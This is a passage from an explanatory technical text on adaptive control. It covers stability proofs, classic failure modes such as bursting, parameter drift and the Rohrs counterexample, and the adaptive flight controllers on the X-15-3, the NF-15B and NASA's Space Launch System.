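The rate of drift no longer appears. If $a$ never exceeds 10, setting $\ell = 12$ makes $V'$ at most $-2e^2$, however fast $a$ moves, and the lean goes to zero. The number $\ell$ appears only in the proof, so the controller doesn't need its value. *Adaptive Control with Guaranteed Transient Behavior and Zero Steady-State Error* (2022) develops this technique, called congelation of variables, for plants with several variables. For a machine that must follow a moving command, the new $V$ also leaves an extra term, which depends on how far $a$ ranges and not on how fast it moves. An extra term of unknown sign therefore means that one proof has failed, but the machine may still be stable, and another proof may show it.

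### Learning as one more state

Written out together, the machine, the model and the learning rule are

$$x' = (a-k)x + r, \qquad x_m' = -m x_m + r, \qquad k' = g(x - x_m)x.$$

If $a$ is constant, these three equations form a larger stationary system like the one described earlier, and the gain $k$ corresponds to Pacchiardi and colleagues' internal state $z$. The proof treats $k$ as a third state variable alongside $x$ and $x_m$, so $V$ includes both the gain error and the tracking error.

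The enlarged system is harder to analyse than the plant because it contains the product $kx$. This makes it nonlinear even though the plant is linear, so checking its poles is no longer enough to prove stability. But a proof for the enlarged system covers every value the gain takes during learning. A regulator who relied on such a proof would need to keep the update rule fixed and could let $k$ change. If an engineer replaces the rule or raises $g$ during operation, the three equations don't describe that change, and the proof has to be checked again.

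Drift can also be included in the state if the law governing it is known. For example, when $a$ falls as fuel burns off at a known rate, the engineer can add an equation for the fuel and get a fixed system of four variables. This doesn't work for changes that nobody can write an equation for.

### What blocks the move for a large network

The same cancellation works when the controller has many parameters to learn. Suppose the plant contains an unknown force, which the controller estimates as a weighted sum of known functions of $x$, adjusting the weights as it goes. The error in the estimate is then a sum of terms, each a weight's error times a quantity the controller can compute, just as it was $(k-k^*)$ times $x$ above. These terms can all be cancelled, but any part of the force that no weighted sum of the functions can reproduce remains.

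The stability proof fails when the adjustable weights sit inside nonlinear functions, as they do in the hidden layers of a neural network. Changing such a weight changes the output nonlinearly, but the update can cancel only the linear part of the error, and the remainder can be positive or negative. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, this is why many neural controllers with stability proofs have adjusted only the output layer and kept the hidden layers fixed. They describe solutions for some cases where the function is convex or concave in the weights, but deep networks generally don't have that property.

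More recent methods also adjust the hidden layers, but their guarantees are weaker. *System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks without Persistent Excitation* (2025) replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current weights, accounts for the remaining error in the analysis, and keeps the weights within a bounded set. The network's approximation of the plant's dynamics is good only within a bounded region. *Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks for Adaptive Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2024) notes that the network's inputs must stay inside that region for all time, so the stability proof has to show that the plant never leaves the region where the proof applies.

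A network's size and architecture alone don't rule out a stability proof, even for a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Akbari, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, used a Lyapunov function to derive an update rule for all of a transformer's layers. With no prior training, the transformer flew a quadrotor in a figure of eight for 240 seconds, with a root-mean-square tracking error of 0.22 metres.

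The guarantee is probabilistic, because the model of the plant includes random disturbances. The analysis holds while $V$ stays below some level $M$. The probability that $V$ reaches a lower level $L$ at any time after $t$ is at most

$$\frac{V(0)}{M} + \frac{V(0)}{L}e^{-\alpha t} + \frac{\beta}{\alpha L},$$

where $\alpha$ is the rate of recovery and $\beta$ collects what the update can't cancel, including noise and approximation error. Only the middle term fades with time. If $V$ starts at a hundredth of $M$, the first term alone leaves a 1% chance of failure that no amount of waiting removes from the bound. *LyLA-Therm* (2025), which deliberately adds randomness to the weight updates so that the controller explores, proves the same kind of probabilistic boundedness.

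Akbari and colleagues could do this because they knew how the control input acts on the aircraft, measured the tracking error throughout the flight, and designed the learning rule to make the proof work. A developer who retrains a chatbot on its users' reactions usually has none of these advantages. No known equation describes how users respond to the output, the training objective isn't a tracking error with known dynamics, and the developer chooses the data and the update method to improve performance.

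An intermediate case is a network trained in advance to control a plant that later changes in an unforeseen way. In 2021 Annaswamy and Fradkov called the analysis of that closed loop an open problem. The later results establish boundedness for networks whose update rule comes from a stability proof, but they don't extend to a network that keeps learning by whatever method its developer first used to train it.

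## Why have adaptive controllers become unstable despite the theory?

A stability proof for an adaptive controller covers only plants that meet its conditions, and engineers used some adaptive controllers without any proof. In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (2005), the control theorist Brian Anderson reviews the main failures. He thinks practitioners are right to distrust adaptive control, because its methods had flaws that were not obvious at first. He also thinks they need each failure explained and remedied before they can trust the technology.

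### Gradient descent on the error

The MIT rule, introduced in the previous section, is gradient descent on the squared tracking error. Suppose that an unknown positive constant $k$ multiplies the plant's input, and that the controller multiplies the command $r$ by an adjustable gain $\theta$:

$$y'' + 2y' + y = k\theta r.$$

The reference model is the same equation with $k\theta = 1$, and its output is $y_m$. The MIT rule is then

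$$\theta' = -g\,(y - y_m)\,y_m.$$

If $\theta$ stays constant, $y$ settles to $k\theta y_m$. The slope of the squared error with respect to $\theta$ is then proportional to $(y-y_m)y_m$, so the rule moves $\theta$ in the direction that reduces the error. Any fixed $\theta$ is safe here, because the plant is stable by itself and $\theta$ only scales the command.

But for a constant command $R$, the plant and the rule together are stable only if $gkR^2 < 2$. With $g = k = 1$, the controller learns the right gain when the command is 1, but the output swings more and more widely when the command is 1.5, so an engineer who tested only the smaller command would miss the instability.

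The slope calculation treats $\theta$ as constant while the plant responds. When the controller learns as fast as the plant responds, the present error comes partly from earlier gains that it has since changed, so it overcorrects. The remedy is to separate three time scales, so that the plant responds fastest, the controller learns more slowly, and the plant's own properties change more slowly still. An engineer can then hold $\theta$ fixed, let the plant settle, and replace the product $(y-y_m)y_m$ with its average over time. This method, called averaging, leaves an equation for $\theta$ alone.

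Averaging also shows a failure that slower learning doesn't cure. Suppose that the command is a sinusoid and that the real plant lags behind the model by an extra angle $\varphi$. The average product of two sinusoids of the same frequency is proportional to the cosine of the angle between them, so

$$\theta' = -g\,(A\theta\cos\varphi - B),$$

with $A$ and $B$ positive. If $\varphi$ is below 90°, $\theta$ settles. Above 90° the cosine is negative and $\theta$ runs away, however small $g$ is. For example, if the plant contains two further lags of 0.1 time units each that the model omits, $\varphi$ reaches 90° at a frequency of 10. The controller learns from the command $\sin 5t$ and diverges under $\sin 20t$.

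Real commands mix frequencies. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, give a sharp boundary for that case. With one adjustable parameter, slow learning is stable if

$$\sum_k |w_k|^2\,\mathrm{Re}\,H(j\omega_k) > 0$$

and unstable if the sum is negative. Here $|w_k|^2$ is the energy of the learning signal at frequency $\omega_k$. The function $H$ describes how the real system alters a sinusoid's size and timing compared with what the learning rule expects, and its real part is negative where the extra lag is between 90° and 270°. In the example above, the command $\sin 5t + C\sin 20t$ is harmless until $C$ reaches about 31, because the plant and the model respond so weakly at the higher frequency.

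### Bursting after a quiet period

Consider the plant $y' + cy = bu$, with $b = c = 1$. The controller doesn't know these values and works with estimates $\hat b$ and $\hat c$. The designer wants the loop to obey $y' + dy = dr$ with $d = 5$, so the controller applies

$$u = \frac{(\hat c - d)\,y + d\,r}{\hat b}.$$

Under a constant command everything settles, $y'$ is zero, and the measurements satisfy $cy = bu$. An estimator can get the ratio $c/b$ from this and nothing else. The estimates $\hat b = \hat c = 1$ fit the data, and so do $\hat b = \hat c = -0.5$. For any pair with the right ratio, the closed loop is

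$$y' = -\frac{bd}{\hat b}\,(y - r),$$

with a pole at $-bd/\hat b$.

| Estimate $\hat b$ | Control applied | Closed-loop pole |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $u = r$ | $-1$ |
| 1 (correct) | $u = -4y + 5r$ | $-5$ |
| 0.1 | $u = -49y + 50r$ | $-50$ |
| $-0.5$ | $u = 11y - 10r$ | $+10$ |

In every row the output can rest exactly at $y = r$, so a supervisor watching the tracking error couldn't tell the last controller from the correct one. Noise can move the estimates along the line $\hat b = \hat c$, because the data don't correct movement in that direction. The estimate must cross zero to get from 1 to $-0.5$, and the formula for $u$ breaks down there, but a controller that updates in steps can jump across. Once $\hat b$ is $-0.5$, a deviation of 0.001 grows to 1 in 0.7 units of time.

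This sudden growth is called bursting, and Anderson analysed it in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985). The burst usually ends by itself, because the output and the control vary strongly during it and the estimator can then distinguish $b$ from $c$. The estimates return to sensible values and the loop settles. Once the signals are constant again, the estimates can start another drift.

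The missing condition is persistent excitation. Let $w$ be the vector of signals that the estimator uses, here $y$ and $u$. Annaswamy and Fradkov give the standard definition: there must be a window length $T$ and a number $\alpha > 0$ such that

$$\int_t^{t+T} w\,w^\top\,d\tau \;\ge\; \alpha I \quad \text{for every } t.$$

In every window, the signals must carry at least a fixed amount of information about every combination of the parameters. Constant signals don't, but a single sinusoid in the command would be enough for two parameters. When disturbances are present, not every level of excitation is enough. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that all signals stay bounded if the level of excitation exceeds a certain multiple of the largest disturbance. Quiet operation, which looks safest, is therefore when a learning controller is in danger of becoming unstable.

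Reducing the noise doesn't necessarily reduce the burst. In *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, Tsakalis (1997) proved that for a wide class of estimators, an arbitrarily small disturbance can cause estimation errors whose size depends on the range of permitted parameters and the size of the signals. In the proof, the signals are at first so small that the disturbance makes the data look exactly like data from a different plant. The estimator converges to that plant, so its error is large when a large signal arrives. A smaller disturbance has the same effect if the initial signals are smaller too.

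His simulation shows what this does to a control loop. The plant is $y' = u + d$, where the disturbance $d$ is never larger than 0.5 and equals $-5y$ while the output is small, so it strongly damps the output. Over 85 units of time with a small command, the controller learns to cancel this damping by feeding back about $+4y$. Then the disturbance disappears and the command rises to 1. The controller still feeds back about $+4y$, which now makes the loop unstable, and the output bursts.

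A changing plant can produce the same error without any disturbance. While the signals are quiet, the plant's true parameters may drift without affecting anything the estimator measures, so the estimates don't change and become outdated.

### The Rohrs counterexample

In the early 1980s Charles Rohrs and colleagues at MIT attacked an assumption in the stability proofs themselves. The proofs required the designer to know how many lags separate the plant's input from its output (more exactly, its relative degree). Real plants always contain some fast dynamics that nobody has modelled. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983), the plant is

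$$y = \frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}\,u,$$

where $s$ stands for differentiation. The designer knows about the first factor only. The second is well damped and about fifteen times faster, the kind of detail that engineers routinely leave out. The reference model is $3/(s+3)$, and the controller applies $u = \theta r - Ky$, learning both gains. For the modelled plant, any positive $K$ is stable. For the real one, $K$ must stay below about 17.

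Rohrs and colleagues started with a stable loop, with $K = 0.65$ and $\theta = 1.14$, and applied the command $0.3 + 1.85\sin 16.1t$. The oscillation and the gains grew steadily until the system went unstable. With $0.3 + 2\sin 8t$, the system remained stable. At 16.1 radians per second the plant lags by 180°, so the learning process reinforces the error it should remove. There was also no good controller at that frequency. Making the real plant reproduce the model's response at 8 radians per second requires $K = 5.1$ and $\theta = 1.3$, which are well within the stable range. At 16.1 it requires $K = 17$ and $\theta = 0$, which put the loop on the edge of instability and give the command no weight.

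Their results with disturbances are harder to dismiss, because a designer can restrict the commands but not the disturbances. With a constant command of 2 and a disturbance of $0.5\sin 8t$ added to the measured output, the loop seemed to settle into a small steady oscillation, but $K$ kept drifting until the loop became unstable. A constant disturbance of 3 had the same effect. When the fast dynamics were less well damped, a disturbance of only $0.1\sin 8t$ caused instability in about the same time. Rohrs and colleagues argue that even the smallest disturbance eventually causes instability, after a time inversely proportional to the square of the part of the disturbance that remains in the output.

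The balancing machine from the previous section shows where the square comes from. When the command is to stand upright, its learning rule is $k' = gx^2$, so the gain can only rise. A constant push $D$ holds the lean at about $D/(k-a)$, and the gain then follows

$$k - a \approx (3gD^2t)^{1/3}.$$

With $g = 1$ and $D = 1$, the gain climbs to 16 above $a$ in about 1,400 units of time. With a push a tenth as strong, it takes a hundred times as long. This drift is harmless in the ideal machine, because a higher gain holds it closer to upright. But if the motor has a lag, some gain is too high for stability, and the drift eventually reaches it. Karafyllis and Krstic (2024), in *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control*, simulate the same drift under a sinusoidal disturbance.

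In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982), the conference version of their work, Rohrs and colleagues concluded that "none of the adaptive algorithms considered can be used with confidence". That version reported instability from disturbances of a few millionths. Colleagues then found errors in the simulations, and the corrected runs used disturbances between 0.1 and 3.

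Anderson describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control, but treats it as one more failure with an explanation and a cure, which seems the better reading. The command that caused the instability had most of its energy at a frequency where the designer's model was badly wrong, and a model fitted there can't be a good basis for any controller, adaptive or not. The drift under disturbances is a real defect, but it is a defect of learning rules that put no limit on the parameters, not of adaptive control in general. The 1983 text itself rejects the algorithms only "unless something is done" about the drift. *Interactions Between Excitation and Unmodeled Dynamics in Adaptive Control* (Åström, 1984) traced such failures to disturbances interacting with unmodelled dynamics, found that persistent excitation plays a major role, and presented ways to avoid them. A year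 later, Åström and the critics Rohrs and Stein wrote a report together, *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* (1985).

### Redesigning a controller from data gathered under the old one

Many engineers adapt controllers in rounds. They run the plant under the current controller, fit a model to the data, design a better controller from the model, install it and repeat. The new loop can be unstable even when each step is sound. Anderson attributes this to the fitted model being valid only for a restricted range of controllers, which may not include the new one.

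Suppose an engineer collects data from the plant in the Rohrs example using slow commands and a low gain. Under these conditions the plant's fast factor amounts to a delay of about 0.13 time units, and the engineer fits the first-order model $2/(s+1)$. This model puts the closed-loop pole at $-(1+2K)$, so raising the gain should always speed up the response. The engineer chooses $K = 20$, expects a pole at $-41$, and gets an unstable loop. The data and the fit were accurate, but the data contained almost no information about the frequencies that determine stability at high gain.

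The remedy is to change the controller in small steps and refit the model after each one. At $K = 5$ the model predicts a smooth response with a pole at $-11$. The real loop oscillates at about 10 radians per second, which a first-order loop cannot do, but the oscillation dies out, so the engineer learns that the model is wrong while the plant is still stable. This takes time because every step needs fresh data with enough excitation, and it may rule out a large improvement that would have been safe.

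The same limit applies to multiple-model adaptive control, which Anderson also reviews. As Annaswamy and Fradkov describe it, the controller keeps a set of candidate models and switches to whichever one has the smallest error. A model can have the smallest error under the present controller and still be a poor guide to the next. (Retraining a predictor on data that its own predictions have influenced raises a related problem.)

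### What the remedies give up

Engineers have several ways to stop parameters from drifting. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) lists largely the same remedies for neural networks, whose weights can also drift to very large values without persistent excitation.

A dead zone switches learning off while the error is smaller than a threshold, so that the controller doesn't learn from noise. The designer needs a bound on the disturbance to set the threshold. In Tsakalis's simulation, a threshold of 0.6 greatly reduced the bursts but allowed errors of nearly 2 on a command of 1. Tsakalis also proved that a dead zone gives no useful guarantee on the eventual peak error if the plant drifts, because the controller can't follow the drift while learning is off. *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration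 Suppression* (2026) proposes a similar method for vibration control that stops adaptation once the vibration is low enough.

Leakage, the constant pull towards zero from the previous section, is also called $\sigma$-modification. It bounds the parameters without requiring any knowledge of the disturbance. But it prevents exact tracking because, as *Adaptive Control* (2024) notes, an algorithm with leakage has no memory. If the balancing machine stood perfectly upright, its gain would leak away until the machine began to fall. The machine therefore comes to rest at a lean just large enough to maintain the gain. In an example by Karafyllis and Krstic, with a slightly different controller and $a = 3$, the state rests at about 0.31 instead of zero, even with no disturbance. This offset depends on the unknown parameter, so the designer can't calculate it beforehand. A variant called $e$-modification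 makes the leak proportional to the error, so it fades as tracking improves.

Projection confines the parameters to a fixed set, like the interval for $k$ in the previous section. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that many of the results on robustness to unmodelled dynamics and time delays rely on it. The designer has to know roughly where the right values lie, and the protection depends on which values the set excludes. Tsakalis's controller burst despite using projection, because the permitted set included the destabilising feedback of $+4y$. He removed most of the bursting by shrinking the set during operation, using the measurements to rule out parameter values. This avoided the dead zone's loss of accuracy, but his guarantees hold only for a plant that doesn't change.

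The designer can also add a probing signal to maintain persistent excitation. This addresses the cause of the drift, but the signal disturbs the plant for as long as the plant runs. The signal must also be strong enough to outweigh other disturbances and must avoid frequencies where the model is wrong. Kokotovic and colleagues show that if too much of the energy lies at such frequencies, parameters can drift even with persistent excitation and very slow learning. They suggest using filters to give those frequencies less weight in the update.

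Slow adaptation makes averaging valid and leaves time to notice trouble. But the analysis by Kokotovic and colleagues assumes a plant that is already stable. The balancing machine is not stable, and slow adaptation let it lean much further before it recovered. Slow adaptation suits wear and gradual drift much better than a sudden fault.

Newer designs combine these ideas. Karafyllis and Krstic describe a one-variable controller with a dead zone, extra damping and a learning rate that falls as the gain rises. It eventually brings the error below a level the designer picks in advance, for any bounded disturbance and even if the plant's parameter keeps varying. *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024) applies a related method to plants with several variables. In the one-variable design the gain never decreases, and the example has no unmodelled fast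 dynamics, so it doesn't show how the controller would behave on a plant like the one in the Rohrs counterexample.

### Eventually bounded, and broken before then

Many theorems about these modified controllers have the form

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} |e(t)| \le \varepsilon,$$

which means that the error eventually stays below any level above $\varepsilon$. That is a statement about the distant future. It sets no limit on how large the error becomes first, or on how long the wait is.

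In the bursting example, suppose the estimator takes one unit of time to correct $\hat b$ after the loop becomes unstable. In that time, a deviation of 0.001 grows by a factor of $e^{10}$ and reaches 22, while the command might be 1. The loop then recovers and tracks well. Every signal stays bounded, but an aircraft or a reactor might not survive the peak. As with the balancing machine, a safety argument needs a bound on the peak that holds for every starting condition that can occur, including bad parameter estimates.

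If a plant keeps changing, those bad starting conditions can recur, because after a long quiet period the controller's estimates may be no better than they were at startup. Tsakalis observes that guaranteeing a small eventual error on a slowly drifting plant is as hard as guaranteeing a small transient on a fixed plant from arbitrary initial estimates.

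## What happened when adaptive controllers were flown?

NASA has flown adaptive controllers on a rocket plane, a modified fighter and a Moon rocket. The rocket plane, the X-15-3, broke up on 15 November 1967 and killed its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only accident to have killed crew on an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Engineers still disagree about how much the adaptive controller contributed to the accident.

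### How the X-15's controller chose its gain

After a B-52 released it at 45,000 feet, the X-15 rocket plane climbed as high as 354,200 feet, where there is almost no air and the tail surfaces have almost no effect. As it descended, the air thickened quickly, and the same tail deflection turned the aircraft more and more strongly. The pilot selected the gains on two of the three X-15s, while the X-15-3 had a Honeywell controller, the MH-96, that set its own gains.

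The MH-96 converted the pilot's stick movement into a desired rate of rotation $q_m$, compared it with the measured rate $q$, and multiplied the difference by a gain $k$ to move the tail surfaces. In simplified form,

$$q' = -aq + bk(q_m - q),$$

where $b$ is the effectiveness of the surfaces. Under a constant command, $q$ settles at $bk/(a+bk)$ times the desired rate, which is 90% when $bk = 9a$ and 99% when $bk = 99a$. With a high enough gain, the aircraft does almost exactly what the pilot asks, and the designer needn't know $a$ or $b$. But real actuators lag, so above some critical gain the loop oscillates, and the critical gain falls as $b$ rises.

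The gain changer searched for that limit by monitoring the frequency band where an oscillation would first appear. It raised the gain when activity in that band was below a set level and lowered it when activity was above that level. The onset of oscillation therefore served as a measurement of $b$, and the controller needed no airspeed or altitude data.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reviews 65 flights and is mostly favourable. Pilots rated the adaptive MH-96 about the same as the fixed-gain system in thick air and better in thin air, especially during re-entry, where it damped oscillations before the air loads built up. Only two persistent failures affected its performance. But the gain was usually not near its critical value, and the report explains several ways it went wrong.

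One problem was slack in the mechanical controls. At high altitude the gain rose to its maximum, as intended. The critical gain fell during the descent, but the slack absorbed small movements, so no oscillation appeared and the gain stayed too high until a larger disturbance came. This resembles the bursts after quiet periods described in the previous section. Electrical noise had the opposite effect. It looked like an oscillation, so the gain changer lowered the gain when nothing was wrong with the loop.

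The most dangerous problem was the actuators' limited speed. A surface that swings by $A$ degrees at $\omega$ radians per second must reach a speed of $A\omega$, and the X-15's tail surfaces could move at most 26 degrees per second. At 5 radians per second, they could follow swings of about 5 degrees. If the controller commanded larger swings, the surfaces fell behind, and this extra lag could destabilize a loop that was stable for small movements. Large commands also saturated the electronics. A signal stuck at its limit hides any oscillation on top of it, so the gain changer detected none and raised the gain further. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and NASA describes two flights on which pitch control used up all the available movement and the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

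### The last flight of the X-15-3

Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give the sequence from radio and telemetry records.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The B-52 releases the X-15-3 at 45,000 feet |
| 10:31:07 | At about 90,000 feet, the motor of a wingtip experiment starts arcing and disturbs the electrical system |
| 10:31:40 | Adams rocks the wings for an experiment, exceeds the planned bank angles, and the nose begins to drift right |
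| 10:32:28 | Adams reports losing the pitch and roll dampers, which oppose unwanted rotation |
| 10:33:05 | Adams switches to direct control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air |
| 10:33:53 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted 45-degree dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 enters a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drives the tail surfaces back and forth at full speed |
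| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

NASA (2015) reports that the experiment had flown on an X-15 at lower altitudes without trouble. Nobody had tested its commercial motor for high altitude. Adams had also switched his main attitude instrument to a mode that pilots used only occasionally, and his later inputs were consistent with reading it as if it were in its normal mode. Ground controllers had signs of trouble from 10:31:07 but kept telling him that his heading and flight path were good, the last time 36 seconds before he reported the spin.

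### Two explanations of the accident

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky blame the MH-96 controller, which had no proof of stability. They simulated the X-15 with a replica of the MH-96 and represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, paused at about 15 degrees, then went into a spinning dive, with a limit cycle in the adaptive gain.

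They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern design. It combined fixed controllers for ten points along the flight path with an adaptive part whose update rule came from a Lyapunov function. The update rule accounted for the limits on surface travel, so the controller didn't adapt to errors that arose only because a surface had reached its stop. This design completed the flight almost as well with the same fault as without it. Dydek and colleagues conclude that a modern controller would have flown all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safely.

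That conclusion goes well beyond what the simulation showed. The researchers had no flight recordings of the accident and worked from the radio transcript. The simulated wing-rocking manoeuvre was not excessive, although the real one was, and the simulated aircraft never recovered from its spin, although the real one did. The researchers say the electrical disturbance could have caused the loss of effectiveness, but they assumed that the loss was 80%. They also made the fault permanent, whereas the real disturbance ended eight seconds before Adams reported the spin.

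The new controller also measured more variables than the old one, had a better fixed design underneath, and used a different learning rule. In Jang and colleagues' related X-15 simulation, described earlier, a scheduled controller without adaptation lost the aircraft after a fault, so the adaptive part probably helped. But Dydek and colleagues describe an actuator model that limits how far the control surfaces move, and they don't mention a limit on how fast. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), their later article, also describes a design that handles limits on magnitude. Dydek and colleagues' simulation therefore doesn't show how the new controller would have coped with the rate limit that NASA had described in 1971.

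The other explanation comes from a 2014 NASA review. Barshi and colleagues name two causal factors: management had not required environmental testing of the experiment, and neither the aircraft's design nor ground control alerted the pilot to the malfunctions. They list the MH-96 among the contributing factors. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) also concentrates on the combined failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments, and on how these affected the pilot's decisions.

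Both groups had some stake in the answer. Annaswamy and Lavretsky develop adaptive controllers with stability proofs, and Boeing supported their study. Jeb Orr, the technical lead of NASA's review, is also a flight control specialist for the Space Launch System, according to his ACGSC speaker biography. That rocket's adaptive controller borrows from the X-15's.

The evidence favours NASA's account of how the accident began. The arcing, the instrument failures and the drift in heading all came before the spin, and the limit cycle started 36 seconds after Adams reported the spin. These events can be explained without a permanently weakened tail surface, and the telemetry recorded no such fault in the sequence of events that Barshi and colleagues give.

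But the adaptive controller still contributed to the crash. Barshi and colleagues themselves conclude that the limit cycle produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft, after Adams had recovered from the spin. The 1971 report differs slightly, saying that saturation removed the damping and effective control, so the motions left over from the spin persisted until the forces on the aircraft exceeded its structural limits. In both accounts, the gain was too high for the speed of the actuators. A fixed controller with the same gain could have oscillated too, but on the X-15-3 the adaptive rule had set that gain.

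Adaptation may also have mattered earlier in the flight. The MH-96 switched on the steering rockets automatically when its gain was high, and electrical noise could lower the gain. That would explain why Barshi and colleagues describe the rockets as working only intermittently while Adams was rocking the wings. Adaptation doesn't seem to have started the accident, but a designer would want to fix contributing factors as well as causes.

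NASA (2015) adds that engineers had considered the limit cycle harmless. The review used describing functions to find the conditions under which it occurs. This method, from the early twentieth century, replaces a nonlinear part, such as a rate-limited actuator, with the gain and lag that the part gives to an oscillation of a particular size. Orr thinks designers who relied only on simulation might have missed the problem.

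### A neural network on a destabilised fighter

The next aircraft was the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15 with small wings, called canards, in front of the main ones. Its adaptive controller was a very simple neural network, a weighted sum of measured signals. It had none of the hidden layers that block many stability proofs. The network's output was added to the commands of a fixed controller, and its weights changed whenever the aircraft's motion differed from that of a reference model.

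Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes tests in which NASA deliberately made the aircraft less stable. The canards normally moved with the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), which left the aircraft neutrally stable. Engineers multiplied that movement by a number between 1, which changed nothing, and $-1.75$, which left the aircraft almost unstable without adaptation.

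They measured the loop's gain margin and phase margin to see how close it was to instability. The gain margin is how much the loop's gain can change, in this case fall, before the loop becomes unstable. For example, the balancing machine with a gain of 3 topples if its gain falls below 1. The phase margin is how much extra lag the loop can tolerate, measured in degrees of an oscillation's cycle.

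| Canard multiplier | Gain margin without adaptation | Gain margin with adaptation | Phase margin without adaptation | Phase margin with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-0.50$ | 5.3 dB | 6.3 dB | 47° | 47° |
| $-1.00$ | 3.1 dB | 6.5 dB | 41° | 47° |
| $-1.25$ | 2.5 dB | 4.6 dB | 28° | 41° |
| $-1.50$ | 1.7 dB | 5.0 dB | 17° | 46° |
| $-1.75$ | 0.6 dB | Not flown | 12° | Not flown |

At $-1.50$, an 18% fall in gain would have destabilised the aircraft without adaptation, compared with a 44% fall with adaptation. This large improvement comes from flight rather than simulation.

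However, the weights did not settle, especially after the larger simulated failures. To measure the margins, the pilot moved the stick back and forth at increasing speed. The aircraft could not follow the fastest movements, and was not expected to, but the network treated the difference as an error and kept learning. When the pilot repeated this sweep at $-1.50$ without resetting the network, one weight reached its permitted limit. The loop gain kept rising, which brought the aircraft's response closer to the reference model and reduced the margin at high frequencies. Bosworth warns that continued growth could eventually have excited the aircraft's structure. The sweep was an unusual manoeuvre, but he notes that a gust or an abrupt move to avoid a collision might have a similar effect.

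The learning rule responded only to errors and had no measurement of the margins, so it would not have reacted to a shrinking margin until the aircraft began to oscillate. NASA had included two of the remedies from the previous section, a dead zone and a leak. The dead zone stopped the network from learning from small errors, with thresholds set 20% above the errors seen in fairly aggressive simulated manoeuvres. The leak became stronger as the error grew. Neither made the weights converge. In the end, the limits on the weights and the safety monitors in a separate processor protected the aircraft.

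The adaptive margins in the table are also approximate. Margins are defined for a loop that doesn't change, so Bosworth froze the weights at their average over the sweep, a choice he says was made "somewhat arbitrarily." He compared results for weights from different moments and found the approximation reasonable. But the same kind of frozen check failed for the rotating matrix, and it guarantees nothing about the loop while the weights are changing.

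### A gain that returns to 1

The Space Launch System, NASA's Moon rocket, has a conventional gain-scheduled controller, which is good enough in normal conditions. *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of rockets lost in abnormal conditions. For instance, engineers had predicted the wrong frequency for the bending of a Conestoga rocket. When it flew in 1995, its steering reacted to the bending, oscillated, and used up its hydraulic fluid.

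Adaptive augmenting control adds one number per axis, a gain $k$ that multiplies the scheduled controller's command. Leaving out some filters and limits, it obeys

$$\frac{k'}{c} = K_e y_e - K_s y_s - (k-1).$$

The signal $y_e$ grows when the rocket departs from a reference model, so the first term raises the gain when the response is sluggish. The second term lowers the gain when $y_s$ detects rapid activity in the steering command, which usually comes from bending, sloshing fuel or actuators at their limits. The third term pulls the gain back to 1, where the scheduled controller acts alone. $K_e$ and $K_s$ set the strength of the first two terms, and $c$ sets the speed of the whole adjustment.

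If a steady mismatch holds $K_e y_e$ at 0.6 and there is no rapid activity, the gain rises towards 1.6. When the mismatch ends, the excess over 1 decays as $e^{-ct}$. The early design also kept $k$ between 0.5 and 2.0. Halving or doubling a gain changes it by 6 decibels, which is the margin designers normally leave in a fixed controller.

The second term comes from the X-15 and the X-20, a planned spaceplane. When there was nothing to react to, the MH-96 raised its gain until it detected an oscillation, so slack or a saturated signal could leave the gain far too high. The rocket's gain instead returns to a value that engineers have analysed and tested, which also avoids the drawback of ordinary leakage towards zero.

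### Ten years of checking

The algorithm dates from 2011. In 2013 NASA tested it on an F/A-18 fighter that imitated the rocket's slower pitch motion. The rocket's own control software flew the fighter through 95 trajectories, some normal and others with severe faults. In a separate test, the engineers deliberately made one of the fighter's structural vibrations unstable, and the algorithm suppressed it.

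The usual analysis for launch vehicles assumes a linear system that does not change over time, and an adaptive gain breaks that assumption. NASA therefore carried out a separate assessment from 2014 to 2016. *Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall, 2017) describes several methods and what each leaves out.

The original algorithm used one error signal for learning and multiplied a different one by the gain, and no proof existed for that arrangement. After changes to the algorithm, a Lyapunov proof covered the terms that raise the gain and return it to 1. The proof didn't cover the limits on $k$ or the term that lowers the gain, for which the engineers used describing functions.

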